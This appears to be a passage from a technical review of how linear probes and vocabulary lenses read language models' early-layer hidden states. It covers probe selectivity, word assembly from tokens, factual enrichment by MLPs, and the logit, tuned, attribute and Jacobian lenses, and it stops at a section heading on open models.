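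Regularisation, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, can also make a probe miss a property that the hidden states encode. If the hidden states vary only slightly along the direction that encodes the property, the probe needs large weights to read it, which the penalty discourages. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) lists regularisation among several choices that affect probe scores, along with the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unequal class sizes and the split into training and test data.

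Manifold capacity is a proposed measure of separability that doesn't require training a probe. It is based on N*, the number of dimensions that a random subspace needs for a flat boundary to still separate the two classes. With two classes, the capacity is 2/N*, and the calculation involves no penalty and no test set. One experiment measured it in Ministral 3 8B as the model worked through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. At layer 20, the capacity for each intermediate result peaked just before the model wrote that result and then fell, while ordinary linear probes stayed accurate long afterwards. Two layers with equal probe accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how clearly they separate a property.

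### Would a more flexible probe solve the problem?

A nonlinear probe is the obvious way to read a property stored in nonlinear form, but the usual objection is that it may work out the answer itself rather than read it from the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how serious this problem is for part-of-speech tags in ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers. The paper calls its random-label check a control task and defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

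A linear probe tagged 97.2% of the words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.3% correctly but scored 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have reached its tagging accuracy largely by memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered tagging accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly disables inputs during training and was the most popular remedy, didn't consistently help.

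Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which lets a probe rely on it. Li and Subramani's controls for inflection show the same tendency in Llama-3-8B, so some high scores near a model's input may reflect memorised words more than grammar.

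A control is useful only if it matches the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis score higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

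Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. Their argument rests on an inequality that holds for every probe:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average loss)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing h. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the probe's own error, so a better probe always gives a better estimate of what the hidden state contains. On this view, reading a property and learning the task are no different in information terms, and there is no clear reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions control tasks on empirical grounds. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

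If a probe gains nothing, the inequality gives a lower bound of zero, which rules nothing out. In this sense, a failed probe can't prove that a property is absent, however flexible the probe is. Selectivity doesn't help either, because it was designed to catch scores that are high for the wrong reason.

But the argument for using the best possible probe also implies that such a probe can't be used to compare layers. If the vectors determine the sentence, a perfect probe gets the same score at every layer. Pimentel and colleagues accept that it would then reveal something about language and nothing about the model. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a property can be extracted. They don't define ease of extraction, but they suggest that the work of Xu and colleagues may do so.

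Usable information does define it, once someone has chosen the family V. One reasonable choice is whatever the model's next layer can read. Attention moves information between positions through linear maps, as Saurez and colleagues stress, and this favours linear probes. But the MLP in the same layer has a hidden layer of its own and could compute the product in the XOR example in one step, so a linear probe may miss something that the model's next layer can use.

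Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by counting the bits needed to send the labels when the sender and receiver both have the hidden states. One way to do this is to train a probe on the first labels, use its predictions to compress the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far and repeat. The code is longer for a property that the probe needs thousands of examples to learn than for one it learns from a few, even if the final accuracy is the same, because the early batches compress badly. They report that their measure does not need the tuning that selectivity requires. It still depends on the type of probe. A linear probe on the two XOR coordinates would compress nothing, however many labels it was trained on.

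The evidence on whether flexible probes help is mixed. They clearly help in Othello, even in early layers. After layer 1 of 8, the probe with a hidden layer classified the colours with 88.7% accuracy, about 10 points better than the linear probe of Li and colleagues. On the untrained network it gained only about 1 point over a linear probe, so the probe could not simply have computed the board. Flexible probes for colour still improved with depth up to layer 7, so a hidden layer removed only part of the early layers' disadvantage.

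*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) found almost no benefit from nonlinear probes. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer medical exam questions ten times each and trained probes on 12,000 of the answers, half of them wrong, to tell different kinds of failure apart. One kind, which Liu calls overthinking, is a long wrong answer to a question the model gets right at least 60% of the time. A linear probe separated overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger group. Probes with hidden layers did no better than linear ones on classification. On the related task of predicting whether an answer is correct, a support vector machine with curved boundaries raised the ranking score from 0.720 to 0.734.

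Liu takes this as a sign that linear probes already capture nearly all of the signal. That may be right, but the inequality above is also consistent with a weaker conclusion, that the remaining signal has a form none of these classifiers could learn from the available examples. The result is also weak evidence about early layers, because the best three-way classification of failures in the Llama model came at layer 16 of 32. By that layer, the model may already have done the computation that a flexible probe would otherwise do.

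Making a probe more flexible does not help if the information has not yet reached the position it reads, as at "States" before the first layer. A probe could instead read several positions, for example by taking an average with learned weights, or several layers, as Merzouk and colleagues' probe for remaining length did. But wider input makes the result harder to interpret. Because the embeddings identify every token in the prompt, a powerful enough probe that reads every position could score perfectly on them alone by acting as a second language model and working out the answer itself.

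## What happens in early layers that keeps a property out of a linear probe's reach?

A linear probe can fail on an early layer for at least three reasons. The information may not have reached the token position the probe reads. The hidden state may identify a person or place but not yet contain facts about it in a form a probe can use. Or the property may depend on several inputs that the model has not yet combined. All three can apply to one sentence. To judge whether "The currency of the United States is the peso" is true, a model has to combine the words of the country's name, retrieve its currency and compare that with the one stated.

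### Words and names come together at their last token

Tokenizers split text by frequency rather than meaning. Llama-2-7B receives "northeastern" as the pieces "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. As with names, the model can combine all four only at the last piece. Researchers call this combining detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues.

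Much of this local work seems to happen in the first few layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring layers. The models usually kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, but removing or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Attention to the five preceding tokens was also strongest in the early layers. Lad and colleagues propose detokenization as the first of four stages of processing, followed by a stage that builds up features of the text. They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that models may process particular kinds of token differently.

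Pythia and GPT-J run the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so the first layer's MLP receives only the current token's embedding. When GPT-J processes "United States", the MLP at "States" has no information about "United" until the second layer.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested when Llama-2-7B starts to distinguish words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. They then classified the hidden state of each last token by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words, so the classifier was not just detecting tokens that often occur together.

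Attention and MLPs both help assemble words from their tokens. In two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first 2–3 layers, then this attention fell by up to 90%. To test the MLPs, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They used a vocabulary lens to find the MLP outputs at "ing" that pointed to the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Removing these outputs reduced the share of words that the lens could read from the hidden state from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

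That drop is partly a result of the design, because the same kind of lens both selected the outputs and measured the damage. A second test avoids this problem by scoring the model's own answers. Kaplan and colleagues split each country's name in two and asked Llama-2-7B for the capital. It answered 88% correctly. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing the ones that pointed to the country's name lowered it to 41%.

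Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the two roles more precisely in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They split single-token words into two tokens in Llama-2-7B and measured how similar the second token's hidden state had become to the intact word's by layer 30 of 32. The model reconstructed "po" + "or" well and "err" + "or" badly. They copied one component's output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the failed run moved toward "poor".

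Copying any component before layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) had no effect. Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the previous token to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the token already there.

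The same pattern appeared in all twelve models tested, but its depth depended on how a model encodes word order. Models with rotary position encoding, which represents relative distances between tokens, needed 1–5 layers to close 80% of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, needed 5–10. Words split into more tokens also took more layers. In Llama-2-7B, two-token words passed 80% by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6.

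Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter dispute that the MLP performs a discrete lookup, because scaling its output up or down changed the result smoothly. This argument seems weak, since scaling the output of a discrete lookup would also change the result smoothly. A more serious limit is that their experiments cover only words with a single-token form to compare against, which most names of people and places lack.

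### Token erasure

Linear probes get worse at identifying the tokens in a name as the model assembles the name. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text to predict the current token, the three before it and the one after it. They then tested the probes on 5,063 prompts about known subjects that Llama-2-7B completed correctly. Accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject's name, but not at other tokens. The same drop occurred at the end of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, and Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

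Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the tokens "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of the film. But the token information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Kaplan and colleagues copied the hidden state of a word's last token from layers 5–7 of Llama-2-7B into a prompt for repeating a word. The model reproduced every token of the original word in 64% of cases. Those states therefore often contained enough information to recover the word's tokens, at least with a decoder that has learned the word's spelling.

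Erasure is also a more reliable sign of assembly in some models than in others. Feucht and colleagues searched Wikipedia text for token sequences that show erasure. In Llama-2-7B, 44.9% of the sequences they found were multi-token words or names. In Llama-3-8B, whose tokenizer has four times as many entries, only about 5% were, and many of the others were longer phrases.

Incomplete assembly would explain a currency probe's failure in perhaps the first six layers of a model like Llama-2-7B, but not why Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for places and dates kept rising through the first half of the layers.

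### A hidden state can identify a country without revealing its currency

Suppose a model represents each of 100 countries by a random vector e of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so they are nearly orthogonal. Twenty of the countries use the euro, but the vectors don't depend on currency. A researcher trains a probe for "uses the euro" on 80 countries, 16 of which use it, and holds out the other 20.

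The probe can fit the training data by using the sum of the 16 euro countries' vectors as its weights:

w = e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₆

A euro country in the training set scores about 1, because its own vector is part of the sum. The other training countries score about 0, give or take 0.06, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups. A held-out country is not part of the sum, so it also scores about 0, whatever its currency. The probe therefore classifies all 20 held-out countries as non-euro, which is correct for 16 of them and wrong for the 4 that use the euro.

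Now suppose that a layer adds the same vector v, also of length 1 and in a random direction, to the hidden state of every euro country. Each of these states becomes e + v, and the same recipe gives the weights

w = e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₆ + 16v

A held-out euro country now scores about 16, and a held-out country with another currency scores about 0, each plus or minus about 0.3. The probe works on countries outside its training set because they share a direction with the countries it was trained on.

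An MLP needs only one hidden unit to add v. The unit takes the dot product of the hidden state with the sum of all 20 euro countries' vectors, subtracts 0.5, sets negative results to zero and adds 2v times the result. The unit computes the same kind of memorised score as the failed probe, but it succeeds because the model's training text covered all 20, including the four that the researcher held out.

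Even before this layer, a linear formula works for all 100 countries, so a probe trained on every country would have scored perfectly on new passages about them.

Ravfogel and colleagues observed both situations in transformers that they trained to memorise arbitrary facts. When the subjects' embeddings could change during training, a linear map for each relation recovered the answers from the embeddings almost perfectly. When they fixed the embeddings at random values, accuracy fell to chance on the embeddings and was moderate on later hidden states. The model then had to store the facts in the weights of its attention and MLP layers.

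### MLPs add facts about the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues gave the first detailed evidence of this in full-size language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject so that the model no longer produced the right answer, then restored hidden states to their original values one at a time. They considered the states that brought the answer back to be the decisive ones. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. As a check, they edited facts by changing the weights of one MLP. The edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they changed layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL.

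In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the hidden state at this position contains. They applied the model's output step to it, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured the share that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which they call the attributes rate. For "Iron Man", the top 50 tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

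To find the source of these attributes, they zeroed either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLPs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. They conclude that information about the subject comes mainly from the early MLPs, through a process they call enrichment.

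The 88% figure probably overstates how much enrichment contributes, because early MLPs also help to assemble names. If GPT-2 XL does not combine "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" into the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, it cannot retrieve facts about him. The 5–10 layers that Busigin and Pinter report for models with GPT-2's type of position encoding overlap heavily with the first ten-layer window. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure, which reads hidden states through the output vocabulary, is least accurate in early layers. They point out that the rate also rises in the last few layers, where the measure is more accurate.

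*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) comes closer to separating assembly from enrichment. In GPT-J, restoring the earliest attention outputs at the subject's last token had a strong effect, which the paper attributes to the model recognising the name. But keeping all attention at that token corrupted while restoring hidden states as before did not shift the recovery curve. Attention there may therefore help identify the subject but not be needed afterwards to retrieve facts about it.

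### Enrichment in newer models

Later experiments support a role for early MLPs, but their results differ on attention. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied the earlier methods to 17 models. Restoring early MLP outputs helped most in GPT and Llama models. Restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts in attention layers.

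Their tests conflict. They corrupted the attention or MLP layer where the effect was most concentrated and measured how much recovery was lost. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the loss was 8% for attention and 84% for the MLP. They argue that this test doesn't suppress attention properly, because information can take other routes, and they give more weight to an experiment that zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers. That experiment again pointed to early attention. But removing early attention would also stop a model from assembling the name, so the result doesn't show that the attention layers store facts. The explanation that *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives for GPT-J may also apply to Qwen.

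*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar arrangement in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the attention output of the first layer gave a recovery of 0.238. Restoring the MLPs of the next eight layers gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single MLP contributed more than about 0.03, so the model didn't look up the fact in any single layer.

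Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, reached the same conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They took 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and froze the hidden state of the name from some layer onward. The earliest layer at which they could do this without changing the answer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. To find which of the layers up to that point the model needed, they gave the other layers hidden states from a prompt about a different person. The model usually needed several layers, and in 33% of the Llama cases and 79% of the Qwen cases it could skip at least one layer between them.

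The early freezing point doesn't establish that the attribute is fully available in the name's hidden state by then, although Hochman and colleagues interpret it that way. A probe at layer 5 might therefore not be able to read it. They froze only the name's position, so later layers could still work out the answer at the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found that attention often helps to do this. In 30% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked the subject to the answer. In such cases, the name's hidden state may only need to identify the person.

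The same experiments cast doubt on a strict order in which the model identifies the subject first and adds its attributes later. Hochman and colleagues copied the name's hidden state from each necessary layer into a prompt designed to make the model write the name. The model wrote the full name in only 12.9% of the Llama cases and 9.1% of the Qwen cases, even though it had answered every original prompt correctly. A model may retrieve some facts without forming a state from which it can write the full name. But the copying method could also have missed names that were encoded in the hidden states. Kaplan and colleagues used a different prompt and ordinary words, and recovered 77.4% of multi-token words from at least one layer of Llama-2-7B.

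Enrichment at the name may also not happen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared several language models with LLaVA models, which add image input to them. The language models used early layers at the tokens of a name to recall facts, while in the LLaVA models only middle-to-late layers at the last prompt token were active. The paper concludes that the LLaVA models cannot use the early MLPs of the language model they are built on.

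### Some properties require a comparison

A linear probe may fail to detect whether a statement is true even when the hidden state contains everything needed to judge it. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" are true, while "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" are false. If the hidden state at the end of each statement stores the city and the country in separate directions, a linear probe adds a score for the city to a score for the country.

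This is the exclusive-or problem again. Each city and each country occurs once in the true statements and once in the false ones, so no threshold on the summed scores can separate the two groups. Storing "located in France" alongside "Paris" does not help, because the truth of the statement still depends on whether that country matches the one stated. Some layer has to compare the two and write the result into the residual stream before a linear probe can read it.

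Carries in addition look like a similar case, but a less clear one. Yan's carry probes failed before layer 14 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The ones digits produce a carry if they add up to at least 10, so a linear probe could read the carry by adding the digits if the last token's hidden state stored both as separate numbers. The probes therefore probably failed for some reason besides the model not having computed the carry yet. At least one of the digits may not have reached the last token, or may not have been there in a form that a linear probe could use.

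The last digit of an unrestricted sum is a better example. If each number ends in 1 or 6, the sum ends in 2 when those digits match (1 + 1 or 6 + 6) and in 7 when they differ. No linear probe on the two separate digits can get all four cases right.

Geva and colleagues found experimental evidence for a property that depends on two inputs. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model needs both the company and the relation at the last token. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%.

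The answer was not prominent in the subject's hidden state before attention produced it. At the layers where this happened, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, but first in the attention output. A probe for "Apple" at the word "by" has little to detect until attention moves the answer there. A probe at "Music" may find the answer among many other attributes, if the model has a consistent direction for companies that Apple owns.

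### How to tell the causes apart

Changing what a probe predicts and which examples it is tested on can distinguish most of the causes without any intervention in the model. The table lists the results to expect from each cause for a probe at one token position and layer.

| Test | The name is not yet assembled | The entity is clear but the attribute is missing | The inputs are there but not combined |
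|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the entity, on new passages | Fails for names that share a last token | Succeeds | Succeeds for each input |
| Linear probe for the property, on new passages about entities from training | Fails for the same names | Succeeds | Fails on new pairings |
| Linear probe for the property, on entities held out of training | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Probe with a hidden layer, on new pairings of inputs from training | Fails | Not applicable to a property of one entity | Can succeed, if it learns the rule |

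Names such as "United States" and "Baltic States" are useful for the first row because their last tokens start out identical. A researcher who tests only single-token names like "Japan" will not see any effect of assembly.

For the last row, a flexible probe that learns to do the comparison itself is less of a problem than usual, because the aim is only to show that both inputs are present. An untrained network with the same architecture would still be a useful baseline, as it was for Othello.

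Interventions can check whether the model depends on the suspected step. To test for assembly, a researcher could block attention from the last token of a name to its earlier tokens, starting at a chosen layer. If this ruins the model's answer, the last token still lacked information from them at that layer. To test for enrichment, the researcher would remove MLP outputs only after that point, which would avoid the overlap that complicates Geva and colleagues' 88% figure. If the property depends on comparing two inputs, swapping one of them between prompts should change the judgement only if the swap comes before the layer where the comparison happens.

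A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because removing a layer may leave the answer intact even if the model normally relies on that layer. Other layers may take over. Hochman and colleagues found a second, usually deeper set of layers that could produce the same fact in 80% of the Llama cases and 83% of the Qwen cases. They do not know whether models use this second set when nobody intervenes.

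A simple first test would use the currency probe that Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained on GPT-J. Its low accuracy was apparently measured on countries held out of training. Testing it on new passages about the training countries as well would show whether GPT-J's early hidden states failed to identify the country, or identified it without a direction shared by countries with the same currency.

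## Do vocabulary lenses read early layers any better?

Vocabulary lenses mostly read early layers no better than linear probes. Newer lenses produce sensible words several layers earlier than the original lens, but their output is still largely noise in roughly the first third of a model. However, a lens can give answers that a probe's training set doesn't include, because it scores every token in the model's vocabulary.

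### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate hidden state h:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the normalisation that the model applies just before it. The model adds the outputs of all the remaining layers to h before applying either. The lens leaves out those outputs, so it shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

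On GPT-2, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that other models are much harder to read. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant that keeps the model's last layer.

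One problem is that the lens reads an early layer as if it represented "dollar" in the same direction as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the hidden states vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B. The patterns differed more the further apart two layers were, often with a sharp change at the end of the network.

The later layers' average contribution is also not zero, so leaving them out favours some tokens over others regardless of the input. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differ by 0.0068 bits.

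Finally, an early hidden state mostly contains information about the current token, while the output step uses the hidden state to predict the next one. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. A comment on *interpreting GPT* describes this as a trade-off between preserving the current token and producing the next.

### The tuned lens

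Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to learn a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and b stands in for the average contribution of the layers in between. Training adjusts both so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction, while the model stays frozen. Training needs no labels, and fitting every layer of a model takes less than an hour on one eight-GPU machine.

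The tuned lens had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. It also recovered correct answers that were missing from the final output. When Belrose and colleagues gave three models few-shot prompts with incorrect examples, the lens's accuracy peaked 40–45% of the way through the layers and fell to chance at the last layer.

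Lower perplexity in the first layers is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the two lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over the first third of the layers, A was close to the identity matrix, so it changed little. Removing b made the two lenses' readings almost identical.

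Since b is the same for every input, the early gain came from correcting an average error, not from reading more out of the hidden state, so it does not count as usable information. But the result covers one model and may depend on how the lens was trained. Belrose and colleagues start A at the identity and train for only 250 steps, so similar training could leave A close to the identity.

Longer training would not remove the lens's main limits. The final normalisation divides all token scores by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) make this point about a different lens in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, but it applies here too. The ranking then depends on scores of the form Wh + b, as in the currency probe, except that W has a row for every vocabulary token instead of every currency.

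A tuned lens therefore can't recover the product in the exclusive-or example, or information that hasn't reached the position it reads. Its training target also rewards only properties that help to predict the next token, so the lens may miss others, even if they would be easy to read.

### A lens for one relation

The attribute lens in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* deals with this last problem by fixing the relation in advance. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of a subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a prompt about the instrument he plays. Let F(s) be the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The Jacobian ∂F/∂s is a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of F(s) changes with each entry of s.

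Hernandez and colleagues computed it for eight examples of a relation and took averages:

W = average of ∂F/∂s

b = average of F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s

LRE(s) = βWs + b

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. Small changes in s underestimate the effect of replacing one subject with another, so the factor β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this. The attribute lens reads a hidden state by applying this map and then the model's output step.

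On GPT-J, the map gave the same first token as the model more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations tested. The rate was 84–87% for capital cities, depending on the wording of the prompt, and 92–93% for superlatives of adjectives, but only 41–46% for people's occupations. No linear method tested exceeded 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J itself named them correctly for 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't reliably encode such a large range of names in linear form at a single layer.

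Ghandeharioun and colleagues' trained probe scored 0% on capitals with the same model, apparently because it had no output for the cities it was tested on. The map can output cities outside its eight examples because its outputs cover the full vocabulary.

The map can also work fairly early. For the sport an athlete plays, it was accurate from about layer 7 of GPT-J's 28 layers until layer 17, where its accuracy dropped sharply. The drop disappeared when the prompt gave only names and sports, so that the answer came directly after the name. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that with other prompts, the later layers discard the attribute to make room for the next word.

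Because W comes from the model's own later layers, the map might supply the fact itself instead of finding it in s. In a test of a version of this idea, the method did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding. The early layers therefore contribute something the map depends on, which could be either the fact itself or a clearer representation of the subject.

In one test, the lens recovered facts that the prompt had led GPT-J to misstate. For example, one prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then began the sentence again for the model to complete. The correct answer was the model's top prediction for 2% of 11,891 such prompts and the lens's top prediction for 54%. Part of that gap reflects the model's ranking more than its knowledge, since the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions for 41% of the prompts.

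### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues use the same idea without choosing a relation. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a hidden state affects what the model says in general:

J(ℓ) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ)h))

Here h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer state at the same position or a later one. The derivatives were computed on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text like that used in pretraining. Averaging them over pairs of positions within each sequence, and then over sequences, gave one matrix per layer. For Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

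Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from how one particular text uses it. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model may say some time after the current token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the strongest derivatives link a position to itself or involve a few specific positions. It treats the others as noise and proposes leaving out the weaker pairs of positions. Gurnee and colleagues found only small differences between the variants they tried.

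Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens back into the logit lens. The Jacobian lens differs from the tuned lens in where its matrix comes from. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state correlates with the next token, but later layers cancel it before it affects the output. The tuned lens will use this coordinate because it helps predict the output, but the Jacobian lens will ignore it because changing it has no effect on the output.

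On a two-step question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths of Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward. The logit lens also showed "Mars", but before 58% of the depth it produced only fragments such as "vah". Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unstated intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered that step most often on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two.

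They also tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they swapped the hidden states' components along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The Jacobian lens averages over contexts, so it would miss a coordinate that matters in every context if the direction of its effect depends on the context. In the exclusive-or example, if a later layer computes the product ab, the effect of a small change in a equals b. That is +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half, so the average is zero.

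### What the lenses show at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. The table summarises their comparison for Sonnet 4.5.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise | Logit lens plus a constant correction | Mostly noise |
| 38–58% | Few intermediate steps | Often the eventual output | First intermediate steps |
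| 62–92% | Many intermediate steps | Mostly the eventual output | Intermediate steps |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

The reported meaningful band for the Jacobian lens runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below that band, the lens's top token almost never matched the model's next token, and it persisted across neighbouring positions hardly more than chance would predict. The directions for all the vocabulary tokens also lay in a small part of the space, which makes words hard to tell apart with the lens.

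All of these measurements use the lens itself, so they can't show whether a layer has nothing to read or the lens fails to read it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. They note that the early layers are far from the final one, so an averaged Jacobian may describe the connection between them badly. This could happen, for example, if effects cancel in the average, as in the exclusive-or example.

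One of their experiments gives some independent support for a change at 38% of the depth. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured where the hidden state fell between the states for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, that position shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From 38% of the depth onward, the state stayed close to one country's state and then switched abruptly to the other's.

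The same experiment shows that a lens can miss something an early layer contains. With an unmixed embedding, the stream at that position starts as the vector for one country, which a linear probe could identify easily. Yet the lens didn't rank the country highly in the first layers. It did so a few layers later, still well before 38%, so the early readings are not all noise. But here they revealed the identity of the input token, which probes already read well in early layers.

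There is no sign that the lens detects sums sooner than a probe does. Claude Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49. None of these numbers was among the lens's top tokens in roughly the first third of the model's depth. 21 pulled ahead at around 71% of the depth, 42 did so about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Yan's linear probes for sums in Llama-3-8B-Instruct were close to 100% accurate by layer 19 of 32, or 59% of the depth. The models and problems differ too much for a direct comparison.

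### Tests on open models

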